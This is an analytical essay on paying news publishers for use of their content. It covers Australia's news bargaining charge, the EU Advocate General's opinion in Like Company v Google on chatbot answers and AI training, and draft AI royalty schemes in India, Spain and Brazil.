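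A committee of the Law Council of Australia warned in December 2025 that defining the covered services in legislation was unnecessarily rigid and would make it hard to capture future developments. The 2021 code was more flexible because it left "digital platform" undefined. Under the new law, ministers can make rules that exempt services or raise the user thresholds, but adding chatbots would apparently require amending it. In *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, a speech to Parliament, the independent member Scamps (2026) asked for a way to update the definitions and warned against a law designed around "yesterday's technology".

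A good argument for fixed definitions here is that the charge is in effect a tax, and companies need to know in advance whether they owe it. No Treasurer ever used the flexible power in the 2021 code, so flexibility alone would not have brought AI companies in. But Parliament could have defined search by what the service does for users, such as answering questions from the web, rather than by how the software produces the answer.

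The government has promised to deal with AI in a separate regulatory response, which UTS says it is asking people to take on trust. Parliament also has a joint committee on AI, which took submissions until 14 September, according to AGS's *Last week in Parliament* (2026).

Payments for AI uses of news might still reduce the charge. The offset covers money paid in connection with news that any company in the group makes publicly available online, so a group could owe the charge for one service and earn the offset through another. In July 2026 Nine agreed to let Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, show headlines, snippets and summaries from its newspapers, for an undisclosed sum (AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026)). If LinkedIn meets the thresholds, Microsoft could argue that the Copilot payments reduce LinkedIn's charge, even though the charge does not apply to Copilot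 itself. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June and AdNews reported the deal on 3 July, so the payments probably come too late to count in the first year.

### Big publishers and double payment

Critics say the charge will mostly benefit the largest publishers. When the bill was introduced, UTS wrote that its bargaining provisions were essentially designed to help Australia's larger media organisations. The 25% cap doesn't prevent this, since a platform can offset its whole charge through deals with four large groups. If four platforms signed eight deals each, there would be 32 deals, slightly fewer than under the old code, and many could be with the same few companies.

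The government's answer is the higher offset for small publishers. A platform that cared only about cost would prefer deals with them, because it could offset the charge in the example by spending A$55 million instead of A$73.3 million. But platforms also want to avoid trouble, and the August negotiations showed how much influence News Corp and Nine have in Canberra. Organisations representing independent publishers had asked the government to reserve at least 25% of the deals for small and medium publishers. This would have been a stronger safeguard than the higher offset, but the final law doesn't include it.

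Several submissions to the government's consultation also objected to what they called double-dipping, because a publisher with a platform deal can still claim its full share of the distribution fund. For example, if large publishers' deals cleared three quarters of the A$110 million, and those publishers employed 60% of the eligible workers, they would also receive nearly A$15 million of the A$24.75 million left to share by headcount.

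Excluding publishers that signed deals from the fund, however, would give them a reason to refuse, and the law is meant to encourage deals. Reducing a publisher's share by part of what it earned from deals would have been a reasonable compromise, but the publisher would then have had to disclose its contracts to the department.

### The trade dispute

Meta called the scheme "discriminatory" and "grossly unfair", according to McNamara's *Amended NBI finally goes before Parliament* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that the charge breaks the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, which requires each country to treat the other's suppliers no worse than similar domestic ones. Article 11.9.2(a) of the agreement also forbids governments from making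 an advantage, such as tax relief, depend on domestic content.

The complaint about unequal treatment is the weaker of the two. The law does not mention nationality, and TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, is likely to be covered. An Australian platform of the same size would owe the same charge, but none exists, so in practice only foreign companies will pay.

The domestic-content argument is harder to answer, because a platform can reduce its charge by paying an Australian newspaper but not an American one. Australia could reply that it is funding local journalism rather than favouring local goods. The outcome would depend on how the agreement's exceptions apply, which CCIA's paper does not discuss.

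UTS had argued from the start for a simpler tax, with no deals and the proceeds shared among all news organisations. That would avoid the domestic-content problem, since no platform could lower its bill by buying Australian news. Sharing the proceeds only among Australian publishers might raise other objections, though. UTS suspects that the government tied the charge to the bargaining code partly because of trade concerns. If so, the deals were meant to make the charge more acceptable to Washington, but they gave CCIA its best legal argument.

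CCIA also points out that a platform owes the charge even if it carries no news, which undermines Mulino's defense of the law, that platforms are paying for something they use. A government that wants to stop platforms from avoiding the charge by dropping news cannot also make payment depend on using news, so it would do better to defend the charge openly as a tax that funds journalism. CCIA wants Australia to repeal the law and the United States to prepare trade measures in response.

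## When a chatbot answers instead of linking

Australia's new charge does not apply to search services that rely mainly on large language models. The EU's Article 15 has no such exclusion and names no products, so it could cover a chatbot even though the EU adopted it more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

The EU's Court of Justice now has to decide whether it does, in *Like Company v Google*, its first case about generative AI. The Court held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who also advised the judges in Meta's dispute with the Italian regulator, delivered his opinion on 3 November. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not ruled yet.

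### How a chatbot uses an article

A language model learns from a huge collection of text during training, and then writes by predicting what should come next. Because training ends before the public can use the model, the model alone knows nothing about this morning's news. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes up for this by fetching current web pages. When somebody asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, about a recent event, roughly this happens:

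1. The chatbot turns the question into one or more web searches.
2. It runs them against a search index, in Gemini's case Google's own, and picks the most relevant pages.
3. It loads the text of those pages and selects useful passages.
4. It gives the passages to the model together with the user's question.
5. The model writes an answer based on them.

An article can be copied at several points. Google's crawler copied it earlier, when it indexed the site for search. In steps 3 and 4, the chatbot makes temporary copies that the user never sees. The answer may also repeat some of the article's sentences. Training is a separate process, and any copies for it were made months before the question.

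People easily confuse retrieval with training. After the March hearing, the copyright scholar Guadamuz (2026) complained in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* that Szpunar's questions had mixed the two up. Szpunar kept them apart in his opinion and reached very different conclusions about each.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several free Hungarian websites that earn money from advertising. In July 2023 one of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, published an article about Kozsó, a well-known singer who dreamed of keeping dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article in Hungarian. According to the answer, the dolphins would live at Tihany, a peninsula in the lake, in a pool that measured 25 by 15 metres, was 5 metres deep and had a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The answer also mentioned critics who feared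 the dolphins would not adapt.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts from the opinion that the chatbot made up the pool and the critics, neither of which was in the article. A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres in any case.

Like Company sued Google in the Budapest Regional Court for using its articles between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right and does not claim copyright in the articles, so the case is a fairly pure test of Article 15. The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, which Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out in full. In simpler words, they are:

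- If a chatbot displays text that partly matches a publisher's page, and the text is long enough for Article 15 to protect it, does this communicate the article to the public? Does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
- Does training a language model reproduce press publications?
- If it does, does the text and data mining exception allow it?
- When a user's prompt matches or refers to an article and the chatbot then displays part or all of it, has the company that runs the chatbot reproduced the article?

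The Hungarian judges also wondered whether Article 15 covers chatbots at all, since chatbots appeared after the EU had adopted it.

Google argued that its answers reach only people who could already read the open website, and that they stay within the "very short extracts" that Article 15 exempts. It added that the model had invented most of the dolphin answer, so that material did not come from Like Company. The publisher replied that at most an article's title is exempt. It said that letting Google list a page in search results does not give it permission to retell the page in a chatbot.

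### What the Advocate General proposed

Szpunar thought that Article 15, despite its age, covers a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a query, because the chatbot makes an online use of the article. The harder question was when that use needs the publisher's permission.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the press release on the opinion, Szpunar thinks the press publishers' right covers the particular way an article expresses the news, not the facts it reports. In his view, the right exists to protect the investment in producing a publication and should not give publishers a monopoly on the news itself.

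On this view, a chatbot can infringe a publisher's right to control copies in two ways. It can obtain the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round a paywall or an effective block against scraping (the automated copying of websites). It can also give an answer that reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer that only reports the facts of a lawfully obtained article does not infringe this right.

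Article 15 also gives publishers the right to decide whether to make their articles available to the public. Szpunar would generally find a breach of that right only when an article's expression is *systematically* recognisable in the chatbot's answers about it. To show this, a publisher would need to collect many answers, but Like Company has produced one.

A chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. This partly answers the Hungarian court's question about prompts. A provider with good safeguards can probably avoid liability when a user tricks its chatbot into reciting an article, but a provider can't blame users if its chatbot routinely recites articles.

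Google had also argued that a publisher who leaves articles open on the web implicitly agrees to their use by chatbots. Szpunar rejected this. The German patent office's arbitration board had likewise declined in 2015 to infer consent to snippets.

Szpunar's opinion went against Google on consent, and Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) treated it as bad news for the company. But Szpunar also thought that Like Company's only example probably did not infringe and that Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures.

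The hallucination seems to have helped Google. An answer full of invented details repeats little of the article's expression, so a less accurate answer is less likely to infringe Article 15. A publisher whose name appears beside a description of a pool that never existed has a legitimate complaint, but Article 15 offers it no remedy.

### Three answers about one article

Suppose a local newspaper story opens, "The last ferry will leave Harsund on a Sunday, which suits a council that has not answered its phone on a weekday since June." The reporter has obtained leaked minutes showing that the ferry company asked for €400,000 and that councillors refused by six votes to five. A reader asks a chatbot why the ferry is stopping.

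A facts-only answer might read, "The Harsund ferry is closing because the council voted 6–5 against a €400,000 subsidy." A close paraphrase would follow the whole article in order, keep its details and begin with something like "Harsund's final ferry departs on a Sunday, fittingly for a council that has ignored weekday calls since June." A copied answer would reproduce the newspaper's sentences word for word. The table shows how each would probably fare under Szpunar's test.

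| Answer | Article free to read | Article behind a paywall that the chatbot got round |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Free | Infringes |
| Close paraphrase of the whole article | Infringes | Infringes |
| The opening sentence, copied | Probably free | Infringes |
| Most of the article, copied | Infringes | Infringes |

The close paraphrase is still a problem despite its different wording, because the newspaper's way of telling the story is recognisable and the reader has no reason to open the article. The copied opening sentence is instantly recognisable, but a reader who sees only that sentence still doesn't know why the ferry is closing. The sentence may also count as a very short extract, although France and Italy define such extracts more strictly than other countries and might treat a more informative sentence differently.

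The facts-only answer is awkward for publishers because it tells readers exactly what the reporter found in the minutes, and most of them would probably not click through to the article. It replaces the article better than the copied sentence does, but publishers are owed nothing for it. Under Szpunar's test, replacing the article matters only when the answer also reuses the article's expression.

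Publishers may struggle to use what the paywall column offers them, though it looks generous. A newspaper can see the chatbot's answer but not how the chatbot got the facts, which might have come from a rival's free report of the same vote. To prove that the chatbot got round the paywall, the newspaper would need the provider's records or very good records of its own visitors.

### Training

Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training because they were hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an online use of a press publication in any case.

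He answered them anyway, for completeness, but reserved the right to refine his view in later cases. He thinks that training involves copying protected works, but that the text and data mining exception generally allows it. The 2019 directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information. The exception expressly covers the press publishers' right as well as copyright.

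Szpunar also applied the three-step test to this reading. The test limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He saw no reason in the test to read the exception more narrowly, although he accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce what publishers earn from it.

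The exception lets a company train only on material to which it has lawful access. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, this rules out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and bypassing technical barriers. Rightholders can also opt out by reserving their rights.

Legal scholars had disagreed about whether training copies anything. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argued that training as such is not reproduction, because a model stores statistical patterns, not the protected text. Google funded their study. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argued that training may well involve reproduction, and that showing the output to the public may infringe too. Szpunar sided with the 2025 paper on copying, but because of the exception, his conclusion should suit Google almost as well as a finding that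 training copies nothing.

Bonadio and Guadamuz also argued that RAG summaries fall outside Article 15 if they paraphrase an article within the length of a very short extract. This is close to Szpunar's view of short factual answers, so the funding is a weak reason to dismiss it. However, their argument depends on the summary being short, whereas for Szpunar even a long answer can be permitted if it sticks to the facts.

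### A call for caution

Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of academics who take no instructions or funding from interested parties, urged the Court to be careful. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) accepted in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that the publisher's complaint was plausible, but said the facts of the case were unclear.

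The summary of the Hungarian request supports them. It describes Gemini's training as "string searching", a term that normally means looking for an exact sequence of characters. It states that the chatbot is not an information retrieval system, then explains that the chatbot collects data from Google Search. If the Court relied on this description, its ruling could govern products that work quite differently. The answer about the dolphins comes from an early version of the chatbot, and Google has replaced the underlying models many times since.

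Courts can therefore make the same mistake as legislators who draft early, and base a rule on a technical description that soon goes out of date. Szpunar followed about half of the society's advice. He advised the judges not to answer the training questions, but he discussed them at such length that his opinion was, as he acknowledged, much longer than usual. National judges and lawyers will probably cite that discussion even if the Court never addresses it.

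Szpunar's test for answers should stay useful longer, because it depends on how the chatbot got the article and what the reader sees. It would work the same way for a product that read the web without RAG. The judges may still choose a different test. In the Meta case they reached nearly the same result as Szpunar but described the purpose of the right quite differently.

### Can publishers say no?

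Szpunar considered his test balanced partly because publishers can use technical measures to block chatbots and can sue over recognisable answers. He wrote that this leaves them "in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers", who need press articles to answer questions about the news.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, attacks this claim. Schrepel, who studies competition law, counted 34 of 239 points in which Szpunar makes claims about the market, such as how chatbots affect traffic or what licensing costs. Eighteen cite no source. The others rely on legal writing, American court rulings, newspaper reports and company blog posts, among other things. Only one gives a figure, a statistic from a marketing site about searches that end without a click, and Szpunar notes that Google disputes it.

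Schrepel concedes that a claim isn't wrong because it lacks a source, and that several of the unsourced claims are standard. His more serious objection is that Szpunar never considered what each side would have left if talks failed. Szpunar had noted that Google's bots collect pages both for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". He used this to show that leaving a site open is not consent, but Schrepel thinks it also shows that publishers who refuse risk their place in search results.

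Spanish news sites get roughly half their visits from Google. If a newspaper with that share lost even a tenth of its Google visits by blocking the bots, it would lose about 5% of all its visits, and a licence would have to be worth more than those visits.

Google has offered a separate setting for its chatbot since September 2023, which weakens Schrepel's objection for publishers who use it today. The setting was introduced after the period that the French competition authority criticised. It would not have helped Like Company with the dolphin article, which appeared two months before the setting was available.

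His other argument, which doesn't depend on Google's bots, is that a chatbot that loses one publisher can use the next one. In his words, "One side can wait. The other cannot." This hurts publishers even more than it did with snippets, because copyright doesn't protect facts. If the newspaper that broke the ferry story put up a paywall, the chatbot could still lawfully read any free site that had repeated the story and report the same vote.

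Szpunar's claim is much more plausible for all publishers together than for any one of them. If every newspaper in a country blocked a chatbot, the chatbot would have trouble answering questions about that country's news. But collective licensing has barely started in most member states.

Schrepel also criticises Szpunar for ignoring competition authorities. Since 2020, five of them, including the French authority, have examined dealings between publishers and AI companies or Google, and the European Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months before the opinion. The Hungarian court did ask Szpunar about copyright law, not dominance. But he raised the question of bargaining position himself, and the French and Spanish authorities had found or suspected that publishers could not negotiate with Google on equal terms.

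Publishers can more easily enforce the right against a company they do not depend on. *Uitgevers grotendeels in het gelijk gesteld in hoger beroep tegen signaleringsdienst HowardsHome* (Brandenburg - van de Ven, October 2026) reports that three Dutch publishers, DPG Media, Mediahuis Nederland and Mediahuis NRC, largely won their appeal in Amsterdam against HowardsHome, a news-alert service. DPG Media and Mediahuis also have contracts with Google. A publisher risks little by suing a news-alert service, since such a service is unlikely to supply half its readers. The Amsterdam ruling is therefore weak evidence of what publishers could achieve against Google.

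### What a licence would be worth

Like Company's basic complaint was that Gemini's summary was so thorough that users had no need to visit its site, which cost it traffic and advertising income (Nasz Dziennik, *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE*, 2026). Szpunar began his opinion by noting this complaint and publishers' objection that chatbots take their articles without permission or payment. His test covers the taking of articles if the publisher has put up a barrier, but it covers lost visits only if the chatbot's answer copies the article's expression.

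Kitson (2026) reported in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* that a ruling against Google could force it to pay fees and help online media whose traffic has dwindled. That depends on whether Google would need a licence, and under Szpunar's test it could usually avoid needing one by limiting Gemini's answers to facts.

Google and Meta had to remove news to avoid paying under the Spanish and Canadian laws. Under Szpunar's test, a chatbot provider could avoid paying and still answer questions about the news by instructing its model to stay further from the wording of its sources. This costs very little, so a provider would pay very little for permission to follow that wording more closely.

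A licence would be worth much more for articles behind a paywall, because a chatbot cannot lawfully read them without one. Newspapers that sell subscriptions and publish exclusive reporting could therefore gain something from the opinion. Free sites funded by advertising, such as Like Company's, would gain almost nothing unless they also closed off access, and then they would lose the visitors who bring in their advertising revenue.

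Some warnings from the publishers' side are very strong. *Procesul care poate modela viitorul AI în Europa* (Accardo, 2026), a feature published two months before the opinion, has a headline predicting that the private press will die if Google wins. No measurement of how many visits factual answers take from the sites they draw on supports this prediction. Szpunar's suggestion that chatbots and the press might help each other has not been measured either.

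There are still good reasons not to let anyone own facts. Newspapers retell each other's stories every day, usually without paying, and a publisher that owned the news of the council vote could stop its rivals, and perhaps the councillors, from discussing it. Szpunar himself warned that intellectual property law can address only a small part of the changes AI brings.

Szpunar's opinion leaves open whether the duties some countries added to Article 15 apply when a chatbot's answer needs no permission from the publisher. Those duties, like payment, depend on a platform using press publications or intending to, as Wolters Kluwer noted after Meta's case. Szpunar treats fetching an article as a use even when the resulting answer needs no permission, so publishers could argue that a chatbot provider must at least negotiate and disclose its data. Google could reply that there is then nothing to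 negotiate over. Google's argument seems stronger on price, but a publisher can hardly tell whether a use required permission without seeing the data.

### How far the 2019 wording reached

If the judges follow Szpunar, Article 15 will apply, without amendment, to a kind of product that hardly existed when the EU wrote the article. The drafters described an activity, the online use of press publications, instead of listing products.

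The publishers' right covers only online use, so it doesn't cover training, which happens before anyone asks a question. Publishers can still rely on copyright for that, if they hold it, but the text and data mining exception usually defeats the claim unless they have opted out. The exception also comes from the 2019 directive and is worded just as broadly as the right, so broad drafting both brought RAG under the right and gave AI companies a defence for training.

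Copyright has always left facts free to reuse, and a law written in 2026 would probably do the same, so this freedom was not an accident of early drafting. But using it has become cheaper. In 2019 a company that wanted to report the news in its own words had to employ people to write it. Copying a few lines from a newspaper was cheaper for a search engine or aggregator, so publishers could demand a licence for those lines. A language model can now take any article it can read and rewrite it in seconds, so a chatbot no longer needs to copy the lines that Article 15 protects.

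## Proposals to make AI companies pay for content

If the EU's Court of Justice follows its Advocate General, AI companies will rarely need a publisher's permission to use freely available articles to answer questions, or to train on them unless the publisher has opted out. Publishers who want payment would then need a new law or a private deal. India, Spain and Brazil have drafted rules that would make AI developers pay copyright owners, but none had become law by autumn 2026. The drafts cover books, music and pictures as well as news, so newspapers would share the money with many other copyright owners.

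### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published a working paper, "One Nation One License One Payment". As Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) describes the plan, an AI developer could train on any copyrighted work it can lawfully access, and the owner could not refuse. The developer would pay a royalty linked to its revenue to a new central body, CRCAT, which would pay owners who had registered their works.

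The royalty would be a fixed share of the developer's global gross revenue, due only once the developer starts selling its AI tool, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The committee behind the paper rejected both the free exception for text and data mining that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators wanted.

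The plan resembles Spain's 2014 fee, since the user needs no permission and pays through a single body. Copyright owners disliked the plan. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them in the United States, welcomed the committee's rejection of a free exception but argued that creators would "essentially subsidize wealthy AI companies" that could afford to license works directly. That is a good objection for a large publisher that could negotiate its own contract, but a small newspaper that no AI company would contact loses much less by giving up the right to refuse.

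In July 2026 the Delhi High Court disagreed with the DPIIT paper in a case about ChatGPT, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The court held that developing language models would be economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. This is a stronger objection to voluntary licensing than to the committee's plan, which would require one licence from one body.

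The committee also has to decide how to divide the money, a subject the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation commented on, among others. Suppose a newspaper registers 200,000 articles of 500 words and a novelist registers three books of 100,000 words. The newspaper would get about 67,000 times as much as the novelist if CRCAT paid per work, and about 330 times as much if it paid per word.

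The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026. By early October it had not prepared one and had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Spain's collective licence

Spain's culture ministry consulted on a milder scheme from 19 November to 10 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture opened consultation on draft Royal Decree*. The draft, *Proyecto de Real Decreto por el que se regula la concesión* (2024), would have let collecting societies sell developers of general-purpose AI models extended collective licences, which also cover non-members' works.

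A society would first have needed a certificate from the ministry confirming that it represented enough owners. Non-members could have claimed a share of the income on the same terms as members, or objected at any time. If they objected, the licence would have stopped covering their works within ten working days. Developers would then have had to leave those works out, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. No licence could have lasted more than three years.

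The draft set no price and would not have required developers to buy a licence. Training on works without an opt-out is already free in the EU, so the licence was useful mainly for works whose owners had opted out. The ministry expected many owners to opt out and thought this would hold back AI systems that could be strategically important to Spain. An owner who had already opted out of text and data mining would apparently have had to object again to stay out of the collective licence.

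On 29 January 2025, Spain's culture minister suspended the draft decree in order to open talks with the cultural sector (Bustamante, 2025, *Interruption of adoption of draft royal decree*). Some critics feared that technology companies could use the decree to legalise past copying without consent or payment. Only SGAE, a society of authors and publishers, backed it, and SGAE might have hoped to sell licences under it.

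### Brazil and the European Commission

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would require AI developers to pay rightholders, according to Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. By August the Senate had passed the bill, but a committee of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had yet to report on it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026).

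Speakers at a debate in Congress in August discussed paying journalists and other content producers for material that AI tools use (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil. *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* (Menezes and Souza, 2026) argues for payment because copyright works are an input to generative AI. Souza works in the culture ministry's copyright secretariat, so the payment clause has some support inside the government. But the clause is part of a general AI bill, so it has to wait until the Chamber has settled everything else in the bill.

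The European Commission is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 it was collecting evidence for a "targeted initiative" on copyright, alongside its review of the 2019 directive. News Media Europe, a federation whose national associations represent more than 2,700 news brands, responded with its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on a targeted initiative* (2026). It strongly opposed any scheme that would compel publishers to license their work, and asked for voluntary collective licences and for arbitration that an individual publisher could request.

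The federation also wants a presumption of use. If a publisher had credible signs that an AI system had used its articles, the company would have to show that it had not. The federation argues that reserving rights is not enough because publishers cannot see what a model was trained on. A Dutch publishers' association found that crawlers ignored opt-outs in robots.txt altogether, and illegal sites republish paywalled articles, so a developer can collect an article without visiting the newspaper's site. These claims come from an interested party, but use is hard to prove. A presumption would make it easier for publishers to win cases, but it would not determine what their articles are worth.

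An EU country probably could not adopt India's plan on its own. The Court of Justice held in Meta's case that a state may not turn the publishers' right into only a right to be paid, and the option to reserve rights against AI training comes from the EU directive.

### Should a statute set the price?

A study for the European Parliament (2025) compared ways of paying for AI training and found that a compulsory licence, with a regulator setting the rate, was best for overall welfare under most of its assumptions. Separate contracts are expensive to negotiate, and when many owners opt out, developers have too little to train on. Royalties give people a reason to keep producing the new work that AI systems need. The study also found that AI users, rather than the companies, would bear most of the cost of royalties.

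A compulsory licence would probably help small publishers most, because under the press laws platforms mostly chose whom to pay. Under India's plan, a rural newspaper would only have to register its articles to be paid, although the amount would depend on how the money was divided.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) warns that compulsory licences "can set practices in stone" and, if adopted too early, could stifle more flexible market solutions. It considers extended collective licensing less intrusive than compulsory licensing where voluntary licensing fails, because owners can still license separately. Spain's three-year limit would have further reduced the risk of fixing practices in place, since a collecting society would have had to renegotiate regularly.

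Requiring payment could also protect the largest AI companies from competition. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* treats licensing costs as a possible barrier to entry for new firms. India's design partly addresses this, because a start-up owes nothing until it has revenue, and then pays in proportion to it. But a fee based on revenue still takes a larger share of profit from a company with thin margins. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a start-up with revenue of 100 and profit of 5 would lose 40% of its profit, while a large company with the same revenue and profit of 30 would lose less than 7%.

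Another objection to a royalty on an AI developer's global revenue is that much of that revenue has nothing to do with the licensed works, especially if the developer also sells advertising, phones or cloud computing. The same objection helped defeat VG Media's tariff in Germany.

India and Spain both built their schemes around training, but a newspaper's advantage is new reporting, which a chatbot fetches when someone asks about today's events. Google treats the two differently. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that Google defended free training on public web data in a June 2026 policy paper, but said it was piloting partnerships with websites that make AI answers fresher and more accurate. Google has an obvious interest in keeping training free. Still, if payments shift towards fresh reporting, a law that requires payment only for training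 will miss most of what newspapers have to sell.

### Refusing AI use without leaving search

Competition authorities have instead tried to require search engines to let publishers refuse AI use of their content without losing their place in the ordinary results. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has pursued this for Google. The European Commission's investigation of Google's use of publishers' content for AI, opened on 9 December 2025, raises the same question (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). Google's existing opt-out, Google-Extended, covers the development of its models. News Media Europe cites a European Parliament briefing's finding that publishers have no meaningful way to control how AI summaries use their work.

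In the opening bargaining example, the publisher earned 20 with the platform's traffic and 12 without it. Suppose that AI summaries of its articles cost it 3 in lost visits. If refusing the summaries also means leaving search, the publisher earns 17 by accepting and 12 by refusing, so it accepts without payment. Under such a duty, it could stay in search without the summaries and still earn 20. Google would then have to pay at least 3 for permission. If the summaries were worth 5 to Google, splitting the gain of 2 equally would give a payment of 4.

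But Google can write the summary from other newspapers' articles. Suppose the publisher still loses 2 because of readers who see that summary. Refusing then leaves it with 18 instead of 20, so it would accept any payment above 1. Its articles may add only 0.1 to a summary that Google can write without them, so Google would not pay that much. By refusing, the publisher is still 1 better off than before, but it receives no licence fee. Publishers would have to refuse in large numbers to get one.

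A conduct duty costs a search engine little to obey, so it gives the company less reason to drop news than a payment law does.

### Meta's new terms

In October 2026 Meta announced terms that would let it scrape and reuse content from any publisher that uses Facebook or Instagram, including articles the publisher never posted there. After protests it moved the deadline for leaving the platforms from 30 October to 20 November. Theo Bamber, chief executive of the UK's News Media Association, said Meta was "holding news publishers over a barrel" (Brooker, 2026, *Meta 'holding publishers over a barrel', says News Media Association chief*). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether the terms could unfairly harm publishers. In Norway, media companies won an initial ruling that a court must review the terms before they take effect.

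Google made a similar demand for free use in Germany in 2013, but Meta's terms are harsher because its licence covers a publisher's whole website and publishers that refuse lose access to two social networks. Two local newspapers, Fjell-Ljom in Norway and McKinley Park News in the United States, announced that they would leave. A national newspaper with a large Instagram following would lose much more by leaving.

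According to Rijo, Meta's changes to the wording did not satisfy the European Publishers Council, which asked the Commission on 23 October to halt the terms. The Council argued that deleting the word "train" from the clause did not rule out training or AI-generated answers.

The table compares the schemes by what they cover and how a publisher can refuse.

| Scheme | What it covers | What the publisher gets | How it can refuse |
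|---|---|---|---|
| India's working paper | Training | A share of a revenue-based royalty | It cannot |
| Spain's draft decree | Training | A share of what the society negotiates | By objecting |
| Google's paid pilot | Content for new AI features | A private payment | By not joining |
| Meta's October terms | Scraping and reuse of whole websites | Continued use of Facebook and Instagram | By leaving both |

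### Who gets the private money

Google already pays news publishers for some AI uses of their content. In October 2026 it acknowledged paying the publications in its AI pilot for delivering content and for its use in new AI features, and it expanded the pilot, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). The sums are not public.

Most of the recipients known by name also did well from the press laws. Nine, which signed the Copilot deal with Microsoft, had been paid by both Google and Meta in Australia. Mediahuis, with its €40 million from Google over three years, is one of the largest publishers in Belgium and the Netherlands. Meta's planned AI deals in Canada were also limited to selected publishers.

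This sample is biased, because journalists notice contracts with large companies and may have missed others signed by small publishers. But News Media Europe, whose members include large publishers, also complains that under Article 15 platforms prefer to negotiate one-to-one with the biggest publishers, at the expense of smaller ones. It cites an estimate by the Press Database and Licensing Network that a country of five million people, with a united press and agreements with both Google and Microsoft, might collect €1.25 million a year. Across a thousand titles, that leaves around €1,000 each after costs. Mediahuis alone receives more than ten times the €1.25 million.

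Publishers are also trying to bargain together without a statute. Public Knowledge describes one such scheme, Real Simple Licensing, which web publishers and technologists launched. Each site states its licence terms in a form that AI companies can look up, and a collective organisation negotiates and collects royalties. AI companies can ignore the scheme, as platforms have mostly ignored collecting societies in Europe.

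### Can an AI company leave?

Facebook could remove news in a day and keep the rest of its service. An AI company cannot easily remove one publisher's articles from a model it has already trained, so to avoid paying under a scheme like India's, it would probably have to stop selling the product in the country. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia in 2021 but did not.

India's choice to base the royalty on global revenue makes leaving more attractive, though. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion worldwide, $150 million of it in India, and the royalty is 2%. It would owe $200 million, more than it earns in India, so it would save money by leaving. A 2% royalty on Indian revenue alone would cost it $3 million. The global base raises more money only if the royalty stays below developers' profits in India.

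Developers can leave more easily when a law applies only to copying within its own territory. They could train a model in a country that doesn't require payment, then sell it elsewhere. News Media Europe therefore wants EU rules to apply to any model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place.

A company can also hold back a single product. Google introduced AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, in Spain in May 2025, according to News Media Europe. It did not launch them in France until 22 July 2026, and the French publishers' alliance APIG complained to the competition authority 20 days later, Rijo reports. Whatever the reason for the delay, Google was evidently able to operate in a large European market without AI summaries for more than a year.

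Publishers have less to fear from this kind of withdrawal than from Google's exit in Spain or Meta's ban in Canada, because chatbots send them very few readers. News Media Europe, citing the research firm GfK, says about one in 434 AI sessions in Spain leads to a visit to a publisher's site.

That also changes the result of the opening bargaining example. If news is still worth 3 to the platform, but a chatbot's traffic is worth only 1 to the publisher instead of 8, the payment becomes:

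payment = ½ × (3 − 1) = +1

The platform now pays the publishers, provided that they bargain together. For a single publisher that the chatbot can replace, the 3 falls to almost nothing and the payment disappears again.

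## AI statutes whose definitions met a changing technology

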